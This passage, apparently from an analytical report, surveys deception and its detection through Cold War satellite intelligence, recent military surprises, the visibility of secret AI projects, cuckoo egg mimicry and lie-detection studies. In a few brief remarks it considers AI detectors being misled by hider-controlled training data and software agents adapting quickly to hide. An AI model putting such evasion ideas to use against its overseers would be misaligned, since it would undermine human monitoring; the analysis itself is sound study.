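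Defectors are the hardest of the three to replace. Aspillaga and the man who sold Hanssen's file could leave their services and take what they knew with them. Identical copies of an AI system would probably respond to the same offer in the same way, so a rival could not count on finding one disloyal copy among thousands. The people who build and operate these systems could still defect or sell the systems' logs. But if AI takes over more of the work, fewer people may know enough to expose a deception.

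## Satellites and open sources as evidence on state secrecy

Satellite photographs are hard for a deceptive government to control because they don't depend on human sources, whom it could recruit or mislead. The government can only change what is there to photograph.

### Corona and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. US intelligence had missed almost every major Soviet advance in missiles, according to the National Security Archive (2020). In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

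The table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers the US agencies expected, and how many there turned out to be.

| Date | Forecast of February 1960 | Forecast of June 1961 | Forecast of September 1961 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 50–100 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 100–200 | No figure | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

In the first forecast, analysts assumed that one or two factories were producing missiles. They had noticed that the Soviet Union was running fewer flight tests than they expected, and rightly concluded that it was in no great hurry. But they took the continued testing as a sign that the Soviets would deploy the missile in large numbers, when the Soviets had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design.

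In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, reported that nobody had identified any Soviet launch sites. He thought that doubling or tripling the number of analysts would probably not speed up progress much over the next year or two. Even a far more intelligent analyst would have had the same limited evidence.

Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme, ran from August 1960 to May 1972, according to the National Security Archive. Its first successful flight photographed more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, but ten months later American intelligence agencies still could not confirm any launch site outside the test range. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) based its estimate partly on a guess about how much they had missed. The Air Force thought there were at least 120 launchers, while the Army and Navy thought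 there were only a few. Fearon thought fully rational parties would not disagree like this when interpreting the same evidence.

By September the agencies had identified deployed missile sites for the first time. Their new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian), cut the number of ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Many suspected sites were empty, and two of the five confirmed or possible sites were in places nobody had suspected. The new evidence also confirmed an earlier estimate of 250 to 300 shorter-range launchers, most of them aimed at Europe, though analysts had wrongly believed these were mobile. Only the Air Force dissented, with an estimate of about 50 ICBM launchers.

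Parkinson and Potter credit human agents and intercepted communications as well as satellites. But satellite photographs have a particular advantage against large programmes. Suppose they cover half of the places where a state might build bases. If the state has built ten bases at random among those places, the chance that the photographs miss all of them is about one in a thousand, compared with one half if it has built only one.

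Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the new estimate exposed Khrushchev's bluff just as the Berlin crisis was reaching its peak. This supports the view that better modelling defeats bluffs, but exposing the bluff did not bring lasting calm. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he was partly trying to make up for the weakness that the United States had revealed. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites before they were all ready. Even so, the CIA never located the nuclear warheads, and during the crisis it believed there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were about 42,000.

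### What photographs missed

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then expanded its programme to make them. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation of tens of thousands of people that claimed to develop civilian medicines. Satellites could photograph its buildings, but a plant that grows anthrax for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

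In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

India hid its preparations for nuclear tests in May 1998 by learning what American satellites could see. In late 1995, the satellites had photographed preparations at its test site in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India did not go ahead. Before the 1998 tests, Indian engineers worked mostly at night, returned heavy equipment to the same spots each morning, and planned around the satellites' orbits. The United States learned of the tests when India announced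 them.

The American intervention in 1995 probably delayed a test, but India also learned from it which traces to remove. The governing party's 1998 election manifesto had openly said that India would exercise the option to acquire nuclear weapons, but American officials discounted this as campaign talk.

In late July 1990 satellites showed Iraq moving about 100,000 troops towards Kuwait. The leaders of Egypt and Jordan told Washington that Saddam Hussein was only trying to frighten Kuwait into giving him money. On 30 July an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted an attack, but most senior officials doubted it until shortly before the invasion on 2 August. In October 1994 Iraq again moved troops towards Kuwait, but withdrew them after the United States sent reinforcements.

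The same disagreement arose over Ukraine. Russia massed troops near the border in spring 2021 and then pulled many of them back. A second build-up, begun that autumn, reached as many as 190,000 troops by American estimates. The United States and Britain predicted an invasion, while the French, German and Ukrainian governments were much more doubtful. In an essay for 360info, the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke point out that Russia did not try to hide that it might invade. It used the threat to make demands of NATO, which led many observers to think it was bluffing.

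Photographs cannot easily show whether a military buildup is a bluff or preparation for an invasion, because a convincing bluff needs real tanks. The total variation distance between the evidence expected from each stays small until the last few days. The best visible clues are preparations that would be pointless in a bluff. In January 2022, for example, American officials reported that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, where they would spoil within weeks. This clue would become unreliable if a bluffer knew that someone was watching for it.

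American intelligence correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine partly because it had sources other than satellites. But it expected Kyiv to fall within days, because it had counted the Russian army's vehicles accurately and overestimated how well the army would fight. Even when a military force is visible, the state's intentions and the force's real strength can remain uncertain.

### Whether satellites make wars rarer

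If satellites reduce misjudgement, states that have them should fight less. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) tested this with data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Military disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely if either the possible attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did.

Early and Gartzke's explanation depends on satellites being what they call "public" espionage, meaning that the target knows about them and still has trouble hiding from them. Most other spying stops working once the target discovers it, as the Allies feared would happen with Ultra. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they argue that a state with a secret advantage is tempted to use it in an attack, while a visible advantage tends to produce concessions. A state that expects to see an attack coming also has less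 reason to strike first.

The result held after accounting for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But for most of the period, nearly every state with its own reconnaissance satellites also had nuclear weapons, which could explain some of the same restraint. Very few states had one without the other, so the two effects are hard to separate. Statistical significance means only that chance alone would seldom produce a pattern this strong, so it does not show that satellites prevented many wars.

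The study is still the most direct evidence that better observation reduces serious conflict, and it fits the bargaining models in which a good enough detector leads to better offers. But it measures the effect of satellites that both sides know about. An AI system that secretly infers a rival's plans would be more like Ultra. By Early and Gartzke's reasoning, its owner might prefer to use the information in an attack.

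### The case that secrecy is ending

At the start of the space age, only the American and Soviet governments had satellite images, and they rarely published them. *More to See and More to Hide* (Wilson, 2021) describes how cheaper launches have since let many others take part. High-resolution commercial images went on sale around 2000. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) argues that private groups can now disclose what only governments once could.

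In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used satellite images from the company Planet to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. On the night of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, before Vladimir Putin had announced the attack, a team at the institute noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps on a road leading from Russia to the border.

Drones and satellites can make it deadly for troops to gather in one place. *At the Other Side of the Hill* (Garnier and Néron-Bancel, 2024), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes a Russian battalion that tried to cross the Donets river in May 2022. A Ukrainian drone had already identified the site, and the battalion lost more than 70 armoured vehicles and almost 500 soldiers.

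AI could also expose secrets that leave no mark on the ground. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, such as a new way to break a code. A good enough model of the ministers might roughly reconstruct their discussion without a leak. A good enough AI scientist might rediscover the code-breaking method, as academics did with the public-key cryptography that GCHQ had kept secret. The paper treats both possibilities as open questions.

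### Finding nuclear forces

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the most influential argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to find. States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in strong shelters or hiding them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made shelters less effective and better sensors are making weapons harder to hide. They emphasize radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud, and software that combines signals from many kinds of sensor.

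The more often satellites look, the smaller the area they must search for a mobile missile launcher. A launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 20,000 square kilometres two hours after it was last seen. After half an hour the area is about 1,300 square kilometres, and after ten minutes it is about 140. Cutting the gap between looks to a third thus cuts the search area to a ninth, and roads and terrain reduce it further. Large groups of small satellites worry nuclear planners because they shorten that gap.

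An attacker that wants to prevent retaliation still has to find every weapon. The table shows its chance of doing so if finding one weapon doesn't change its chance of finding the others.

| Chance of finding each weapon | Chance of finding all 10 | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A state with ten launchers has much more to fear from better sensors than a state with a hundred. Even against the larger force, though, raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 99% to 99.9% turns a disarming attack from a bad gamble into a fairly good one. The attacker would also need to know this rate, which it could not measure for missiles it had never found.

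Submarines are harder to find because radio waves and light travel only short distances through seawater. During the Cold War the United States listened for Soviet submarines with microphones on the sea floor and often followed them. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, helped the Soviet navy learn how effective this tracking was. The Soviet Union then built much quieter submarines, and the American advantage shrank. In 2020 a group at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s anyway, because several kinds of sensor were improving at once.

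Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, and the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. One possible advance is a magnetic sensor that is better at detecting the slight distortion a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field.

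More sensitive sensors extend detection range less than it might seem, because a submarine's distortion of the magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive detects a submarine only about 2.2 times as far away. To increase the range from one kilometre to ten, the sensor has to become 1,000 times as sensitive. A patrol area of a million square kilometres would then need about 3,200 sensors instead of 320,000. Waves and rocks also disturb the magnetic field, and a more sensitive sensor picks up more of that noise. Detection may still improve a lot, because AI could help to filter out the noise and cheap underwater drones could carry the sensors, but no single discovery is likely to make submarines detectable across the whole ocean.

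Better submarine detection could be dangerous even if the state developing it never intends to attack. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in risky ways in their nuclear forces. If a rival's improved sensors made a state doubt that its submarines could hide, that state might hand more of the launch decision to machines in order to react faster.

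### How hiders respond

One reply to the claim that secrecy is ending is Geist's argument that combining sensor readings can require too much computation. Garnier and Néron-Bancel focus on what hiders can do in practice, which they divide into concealing a force, changing its appearance and disrupting the sensors.

Ukraine has built wooden copies of American rocket launchers. Its officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that these had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, each far more expensive than a decoy. If an attacker's sensors cannot distinguish a launcher from its four decoys, the attacker has to destroy all five to be sure of hitting the launcher. Researchers have also designed printed patterns that hide a car from some image-recognition software when placed on its roof, although a person would still see the car.

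Armies can also spread out, keep moving and transmit less. This protects them, but a scattered army that rarely uses its radios is harder to command and slower to concentrate for an attack. The risk of being found can therefore restrict what an army does even if it is never found.

Jamming a satellite has a different drawback, because it alerts the owner that something is happening. Since China's 2007 anti-satellite test, American officials have warned that an enemy could blind US forces at the start of a war. Burdette (2025) considers much of this pessimism vague and short of technical support. States that buy their images from others can lose access more easily. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait, and that France then refused to sell it more. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access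 to commercial images supplied through a US government programme.

Garnier and Néron-Bancel conclude that observers have the advantage in seeing physical things, but hiders have it when observers must work out what those things mean. They cite the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which surprised Israel despite its having one of the world's most advanced surveillance systems. They attribute the surprise mainly to a lack of imagination, since Israel had plenty of data. Ukraine achieved a similar surprise in August 2024, when it invaded Russia's Kursk region across one of the most closely watched borders in the world.

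States also decide what to reveal. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long examine capabilities that lose military value once a rival knows about them, like the surprise landing in the earlier bargaining example. They expect a state to reveal such a capability unless it is irreplaceable and the rival could counter it. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu describe how a state might reveal a capability during a crisis as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

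If Green and Long are right, the capabilities states reveal are a misleading sample of what they have, because states have the most reason to hide the weapons most likely to surprise an opponent. Better satellites do little to correct this when the capability is knowledge of a flaw in the enemy's radar software or a plan to exploit it.

### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack Russian bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. It had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Lorry drivers carried the cabins close to the bases, apparently without knowing what was inside. Ukraine said it had prepared the operation for more than 18 months.

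The bombers were easy to find because they stood in the open, where anyone with commercial satellite images could count them. Russia had put car tyres on the wings of some, apparently to confuse missiles that recognise targets by their shape. The drones were small and travelled in vehicles that looked like thousands of others on Russian roads. Satellites later helped outsiders check the results. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. Ukraine's secret method was valuable mainly the first time, because Russian police began searching lorries soon afterwards.

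Later that month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began on 13 June. That was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, by the agency's usual yardstick of about 42 kilograms a bomb. Before the American strikes, satellites photographed lorries outside the underground plant at Fordow and fresh earth over tunnel entrances at Isfahan. But the uranium was in containers that an ordinary lorry could carry, so the images could not show whether Iran had moved it.

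In November 2025 the IAEA still could not verify where Iran's uranium stockpile was. The most precise information anyone had about it came from inspectors whom Iran had allowed to measure it, but Iran restricted inspections after the attacks. Satellites and spies could replace only part of that information.

The American build-up before the raid on Venezuela resembled those around Kuwait and Ukraine. From August 2025 the United States gathered warships in the Caribbean, including its largest aircraft carrier, and amateurs followed their movements online. Observers disagreed for months about whether President Trump meant to attack or only to frighten the Venezuelan government. The United States kept the date and plan secret until 3 January 2026, when its forces raided Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro.

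In all three cases, open sources revealed large objects much better than small ones, and equipment much better than plans. The cases are recent and famous, so surprise probably succeeds less often than they suggest. If a state cancelled an attack because satellites had exposed its preparations, the attack would rarely make the news.

### What outsiders could see of a secret AI project

A large AI project needs buildings, electricity and chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, uses up to 700 watts. With servers and cooling, a centre with 100,000 of them needs roughly 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which infrared sensors may detect. Satellites can also photograph the cooling equipment and power lines. The research institute Epoch AI already uses satellite images and planning documents to estimate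 the power of large data centres.

A state could make the project harder to recognise by putting it underground or next to an aluminium smelter, which can use even more electricity. It could also divide the chips among 100 ordinary-looking buildings that use 1.4 megawatts each, though training one model across distant sites is slower and harder. These methods could hide a project's purpose or location, but it would be much harder to hide several gigawatts of new demand from everyone who supplies the equipment.

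The model itself is tiny by comparison. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum. An important improvement in the training method might fit on a few pages. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous new system can also look the same as one answering customers' questions.

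During the missile gap, Americans knew that Soviet rockets worked but not how many there were. With AI, a rival may be able to estimate the number of chips fairly well but have little idea what they can do. The chip count also becomes a worse guide to capability over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a data centre with the same chips could do after two years what would once have taken eight such data centres.

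Even a model's owner may be unsure what it can do. Pruet and colleagues point out that some models can complete tasks only with enough computing power to reason for a long time, so a short test can miss an ability. They suggest governments track how quickly a country could switch its computers to national purposes in an emergency. Satellites could not measure this, since it depends on contracts, software and plans.

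AI could also remove some of the human traces that used to expose secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If AI agents did such work, no well-known scientists would need to stop publishing. Pruet and colleagues think that discoveries made in a small data centre might be essentially impossible to see from outside, even if the same technology helped its owner uncover other countries' secrets.

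That combination could make a rival more likely to attack. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state can wait if it expects AI to improve gradually, because it will have time to respond. If it fears that a few more months of work could give its opponent a decisive advantage, preventive war looks more attractive. A visible data centre would then give the state a target, but seeing it would not show whether the danger was real.

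An agreement to limit AI would likewise be easier to verify for hardware than for capabilities. Governments could check a limit on very large data centres partly by satellite. To check a limit on what models can do, inspectors would have to test the models themselves, which again raises the problem of monitoring that also serves as spying.

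## Field studies of mimicry and detection in animals

A biologist who studies cuckoos can look into nests and count the cuckoo eggs that fooled the host birds, whereas historians and inspectors never know how many deceptions they have missed. Some contests between cuckoos and their hosts have also run for millions of years.

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* (2024) reports 276 recorded host species. The young cuckoo pushes the host's eggs or chicks out of the nest, and the foster parents raise only the cuckoo. Hosts that remove eggs unlike their own therefore leave more descendants. Once such hosts are common, cuckoos whose eggs resemble the host's also leave more descendants. Biologists call this coevolution, meaning that each side's evolution changes which traits succeed in the other.

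Female cuckoos belong to lineages that specialise in different hosts and lay different eggs. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (2023) reports that hosts of the best mimics reject 60–100% of foreign eggs, while hosts of poorer mimics reject 0–40%. Stricter detection seems to have produced better mimicry without ending it.

### Eggs that are hard to copy

When a parasite's eggs match the typical host egg, hosts can become better at spotting small differences, and their own eggs can become more varied. A host female with unusual eggs has an advantage because few parasites match them. As her pattern spreads, parasites that copy it do better, and the advantage passes to another pattern. Biologists call these individual patterns egg signatures, meaning personal marks rather than traces of something hidden.

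Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared the two defences in Zambia. The parasite there is the cuckoo finch, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests as cuckoos do but is not a cuckoo. They replaced one egg in each host nest with an egg from another nest of the same species, then checked for three days whether the host removed it. They also measured how different eggs look to birds in colour and pattern.

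| Host | Average difference between eggs | Smallest difference hosts usually notice | Foreign eggs rejected | Estimated rejection of real parasite eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 63 of 125 (50%) | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | 23 of 37 (62%) | No parasite eggs found |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 33 of 59 (56%) | 52% |

The prinia has the most varied eggs and the crudest detection, while the red-faced cisticola has the least varied eggs and the finest detection. Both hosts would accept about half of the real parasite eggs. They still do better than guessing, because a host that guessed would also throw out half of its own eggs.

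The rattling cisticola is in the middle on both measures. Spottiswoode and Stevens found no cuckoo finch eggs in 211 breeding records and think the species is probably a former host that defeated the parasite, though it may sometimes remove parasitic eggs before anyone sees them.

Hosts don't use all the evidence available. Prinias judge eggs by the features that differ most between their own eggs and the parasite's, but the University of Cambridge notes that they seem to ignore the fine scribbles that only prinia eggs have. Stevens, Troscianko and Spottiswoode (2013) found in *Repeated targeting of the same hosts by a brood parasite* that cuckoo finches can also make the comparison harder by laying repeatedly in the same nest.

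In *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012) compared 40 years of eggs from one site, laid by prinias and the cuckoo finches that parasitise them. The colours of both species' eggs had become more diverse, and cuckoo finch eggs matched the colours of prinia eggs from their own time more closely than those from other times. The evidence is correlational, but it is what one would expect if each species were still evolving in response to the other.

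### What the parasite's genes prevent

Cuckoo finches from different lineages interbreed, which could mix up the genes for mimicking different hosts. *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host-parasite coevolutionary arms race* (2022) shows that daughters inherit their mimicry only from their mothers, which keeps it intact. *Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs* (2016) reports that blue egg colour in the common cuckoo is also inherited from the mother, and that the females that lay blue eggs belong to a lineage about 2.6 million years old.

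The drawback is that a cuckoo finch daughter cannot combine egg genes from two parents, which limits how fast the parasite can respond to changes in its host's eggs. Prinias can combine them, so they produce new patterns more easily. *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* (2022) suggests that this difference may be why cuckoo finch eggs have simpler patterns than prinia eggs.

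### How a host can detect a perfect copy

A host can detect more foreign eggs without rejecting more of its own if eggs come in distinct types. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, studied the zitting cisticola, whose eggs are blue or white, with small or large markings that are pale or dark. No eggs have large dark markings, which leaves six types. Hosts rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs that differed in type from their own and accepted 35 of 38 that matched. Across all 90 experiments, they rejected only one of their own eggs.

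If the six egg types are equally common and a parasite lays at random, its egg will match the host's one time in six, or 17%. Dixit and colleagues estimate that zitting cisticolas accept 15% of real parasite eggs, compared with 35% for prinias, whose eggs vary continuously. The study covered only four species, so the difference might not be due to the distinct types.

Total variation distance sets a limit on detection, but that limit depends on what the detector knows. The parasites' eggs, taken together, can have exactly the same mix of types as the hosts' eggs, so a stranger shown a single egg could do no better than guess. A host, however, knows what its own eggs look like, and the distance between its own eggs and a random parasite's is five sixths. A parasite that can imitate hosts in general therefore still has to match the egg type of the particular host.

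A signature works best if a female's eggs look alike and differ from every other female's. Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, found that hosts tend to achieve one or the other.

### Why hosts raise cuckoo chicks

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs asked why cuckoo hosts are so good at detecting eggs and so bad at detecting chicks. Part of the reason is probably the harm a mistake can do.

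Suppose a cuckoo replaces one of a host's four eggs. If the host removes the cuckoo's egg, it saves its three remaining young, but if it removes one of its own by mistake, it loses one. After the cuckoo hatches, the host's own young are already dead, so abandoning the chick only allows a late second attempt, which produces one young on average. A host that abandons four chicks of its own by mistake loses four young and gains one from the second attempt, for a net loss of three.

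The host should therefore remove an odd egg if there is more than a 25% chance that it is a cuckoo's, but abandon an odd chick only if that chance is above 75%. Suppose a cuckoo's egg or chick looks odd to the host 90% of the time, and the host's own eggs or chicks look odd in 10% of nests without a cuckoo.

| Nests with a cuckoo | Chance that something odd is a cuckoo | Average gain from removing the egg | Average gain from abandoning the chick |
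|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | −0.4 young | −2.4 young |
| 5% | 32% | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| 20% | 69% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 30% | 79% | 2.2 | 0.2 |

At base rates of 5% and 20%, the same detector justifies rejecting eggs but not chicks. At 2%, as in screening people for rare offences, most alarms are false even when the detector is fairly accurate, so the host should tolerate odd eggs too, which protects rare parasites. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (2013) reports that English reed warblers, tested with painted resin eggs in 1985–86, 1997 and 2012, reduced their defences as cuckoos became scarcer.

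The risk of rejecting their own young can't fully explain why hosts raise cuckoo chicks, because a cuckoo chick may grow to several times the size of its foster parents. If a host judged chicks correctly 99.9% of the time, a chick it judged to be odd would be a cuckoo in 98% of cases, even if only 5% of nests held cuckoos, and abandoning it would clearly benefit the host.

The biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that hosts cannot safely learn what their own chicks look like. A host that learns from its first brood may find only a cuckoo in the nest, and will then reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. In the example above, cuckoos appear in 20% of nests. Four hosts in five learn correctly and save one young whenever a cuckoo later appears, an average gain across all hosts of 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16 young per later nest. The fifth learns the wrong chick and loses three young whenever no cuckoo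 appears, an average loss of 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.48. Both products contain the same two proportions, so the loss is three times the gain at any base rate.

Learning to recognise eggs is much safer for a host than learning to recognise chicks. A first clutch with a cuckoo's egg in it still contains the host's own eggs, so at worst the host later tolerates both kinds. But a host whose first brood is a lone cuckoo chick could learn to accept cuckoo chicks and reject its own. An AI detector could make a similar mistake if a hider controlled most of the examples it learned from.

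*Ejecting chick cheats* (2011) disputes how far Lotem's model applies. Some hosts reject foreign chicks, and few researchers had looked carefully for rejection before concluding that hosts accept them. The model also assumes that inexperienced birds cannot recognise a parasite, but first-year breeders of many species already reject parasites. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* (2014) reports the opposite, so the importance of learning probably differs between species.

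### Blue jays and digital moths

In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) had four captive blue jays hunt digital moths on computer screens. Each display showed either one moth against a speckled background or the background alone, and a jay that pecked a moth got a food pellet. A program then bred the next generation of 200 moths, mostly from those the jays had found hardest to detect. The experiment ran three times from the same starting population, each time for 100 generations, which is longer than field biologists can usually watch prey adapt to the same predators.

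An index of how well the moths blended into the background rose from 0.47 to 0.60, and an index of their variety rose from 0.27 to 0.53. To find out why variety increased, Bond and Kamil ran comparison populations in which a formula replaced the jays and favoured moths that were hard to see, regardless of how common their pattern was. These populations became even harder to see than the ones the jays had hunted, but less varied.

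The difference arises because jays that have found one kind of moth look for more like it and tend to overlook others. When searching for the best-hidden moths, the jays became less accurate as the target became less like the last moth they had found. Resemblance made no clear difference for moths that were easier to see. Anything hiding from a searcher like this benefits from looking unusual as well as from being hard to see.

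The jays' average accuracy stayed almost level within each run, although the moths were becoming harder to see. It rose and fell in a cycle of about ten generations, presumably because the jays concentrated on some features until moths with those features became rare. Accuracy increased from one run to the next as the birds gained experience.

Bond and Kamil also describe an earlier experiment in which the hider won outright. They introduced a new type of moth that was so well hidden that the jays found very few, and it drove the other types to extinction.

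Real moths partly fit the main result. *Predator selection on phenotypic variability of cryptic and aposematic moths* (2024) found that camouflaged species vary more in pattern than species with warning colours, but found no such difference in colour. Species with warning colours benefit from looking alike because predators learn to avoid them. Most camouflaged moths also fly at night, so the effect of camouflage is hard to separate from the effect of being nocturnal.

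### Unequal pressure on the two sides

Dawkins and Krebs thought that one side may evolve faster because it has more to lose, an idea they named the life-dinner principle. A hare that loses a race with a fox dies, but a fox that loses only misses a meal. Being slow therefore reduces a hare's number of descendants more than a fox's, so prey should on average be better at escaping than predators are at catching them.

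*Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (2024) discusses the rare-enemy principle, under which prey adapt little to an enemy they seldom meet. With cuckoos, rarity favours the hider. If cuckoos use 5% of nests, poor detection harms a host only in those nests, but poor mimicry can harm a cuckoo every time it lays. *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* (2005) describes the same imbalance for parasitoids, insects whose young develop on or in a host and kill it. Every parasitoid has to overcome a host's defences, but many hosts never meet a parasitoid.

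Among rival states or AI systems, the side with more at stake could also invest more. A government whose survival depends on one secret may work harder to hide it than a rival with many other concerns works to uncover it.

### How these contests turn out

Dawkins and Krebs listed several possible outcomes of an evolutionary arms race. One side may drive the other extinct, one may reach its best form and keep the other from doing so, both may settle at a point where neither gains from small changes, or the two may cycle forever.

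Escalation is the easiest outcome to count. The biologist Manuel Soler found in 2014 that about 63% of commonly exploited host species reject most foreign eggs. Diversification is well documented in the cuckoo finch's hosts and in the digital moths, but these cases don't establish how common it is across species. The clearest examples of cycles here come from laboratory studies.

Host victories are the hardest outcomes to count, because a host that defeated its parasite long ago can look like one that never had a parasite. The rattling cisticola is probably such a host, but this is unproven. Defences can also fade when they are no longer needed. Spottiswoode and Stevens cite village weavers, African birds that people introduced to places without their usual cuckoo. The introduced weavers' eggs became less varied, apparently because some colours protect the egg better from the sun.

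### Differences from rivals that can plan

Evolution has no foresight, so both parasites and hosts miss strategies that a planner would find. Cuckoo finches lay in nests regardless of whether their eggs match the host's. If they inspected nests first and chose only the one in six that matched, the zitting cisticola's defence would mostly fail. Distinct egg types protect the host population as a whole, but Dixit and colleagues point out that an individual female may do better with an intermediate egg that no parasite copies. Her descendants could then make the types less distinct and leave the whole population less protected. Cooperating AI agents could avoid this problem by agreeing to keep their passwords distinct.

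Evolution is also slow. The prinia study needed eggs from a 40-year period to show changes, while software agents that learn to hide can adapt many times in a day. At that pace, whichever side adapts faster could gain a large temporary lead, so the steady balance seen in birds may be a poor guide to a contest that lasts only months.

A cuckoo has nothing to offer its host in return for raising the chick, so the two cannot bargain, and the cuckoo never benefits from proving what it is. The nearest thing to a threat is the biologist Amotz Zahavi's 1979 proposal that parasites return and destroy the nests of hosts that rejected their eggs. A host might then do better to accept an egg it recognises as foreign, in which case better detection would not help it.

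## Experiments on detecting lies told by people and by AI systems

Unlike cuckoos, people can choose when to deceive and can change their story when a listener looks suspicious. For decades, psychologists have asked volunteers to lie or tell the truth and counted how often other people can tell the difference.

### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 reports, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 others. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements that lasted a little under a minute. The judges had no special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

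Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which police officers, psychiatrists, auditors or other supposed experts judged the same statements as ordinary people. The experts did no better. Across all the studies, experts were somewhat more suspicious but not clearly more accurate, as was the case with the CIA under Angleton.

Science News' *Lie defectives* describes research by Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman, who found that a minority of psychotherapists were good at spotting lies about feelings and some police officers were good at spotting lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree, partly because people can score well on short tests by luck. If 1,000 judges each have a 54% chance of being right about any statement, about 23 will get at least 13 out of 16 right by chance. To show talent, a judge would have to repeat the result on new statements.

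### Why people do badly

Truth bias, the tendency to believe what people say, explains why judges in these studies misjudged more lies than truths, but it hardly affected their overall accuracy. They called about 56% of statements true. Bond and DePaulo calculated that judges with the same ability and no bias would have been right about 55% of the time.

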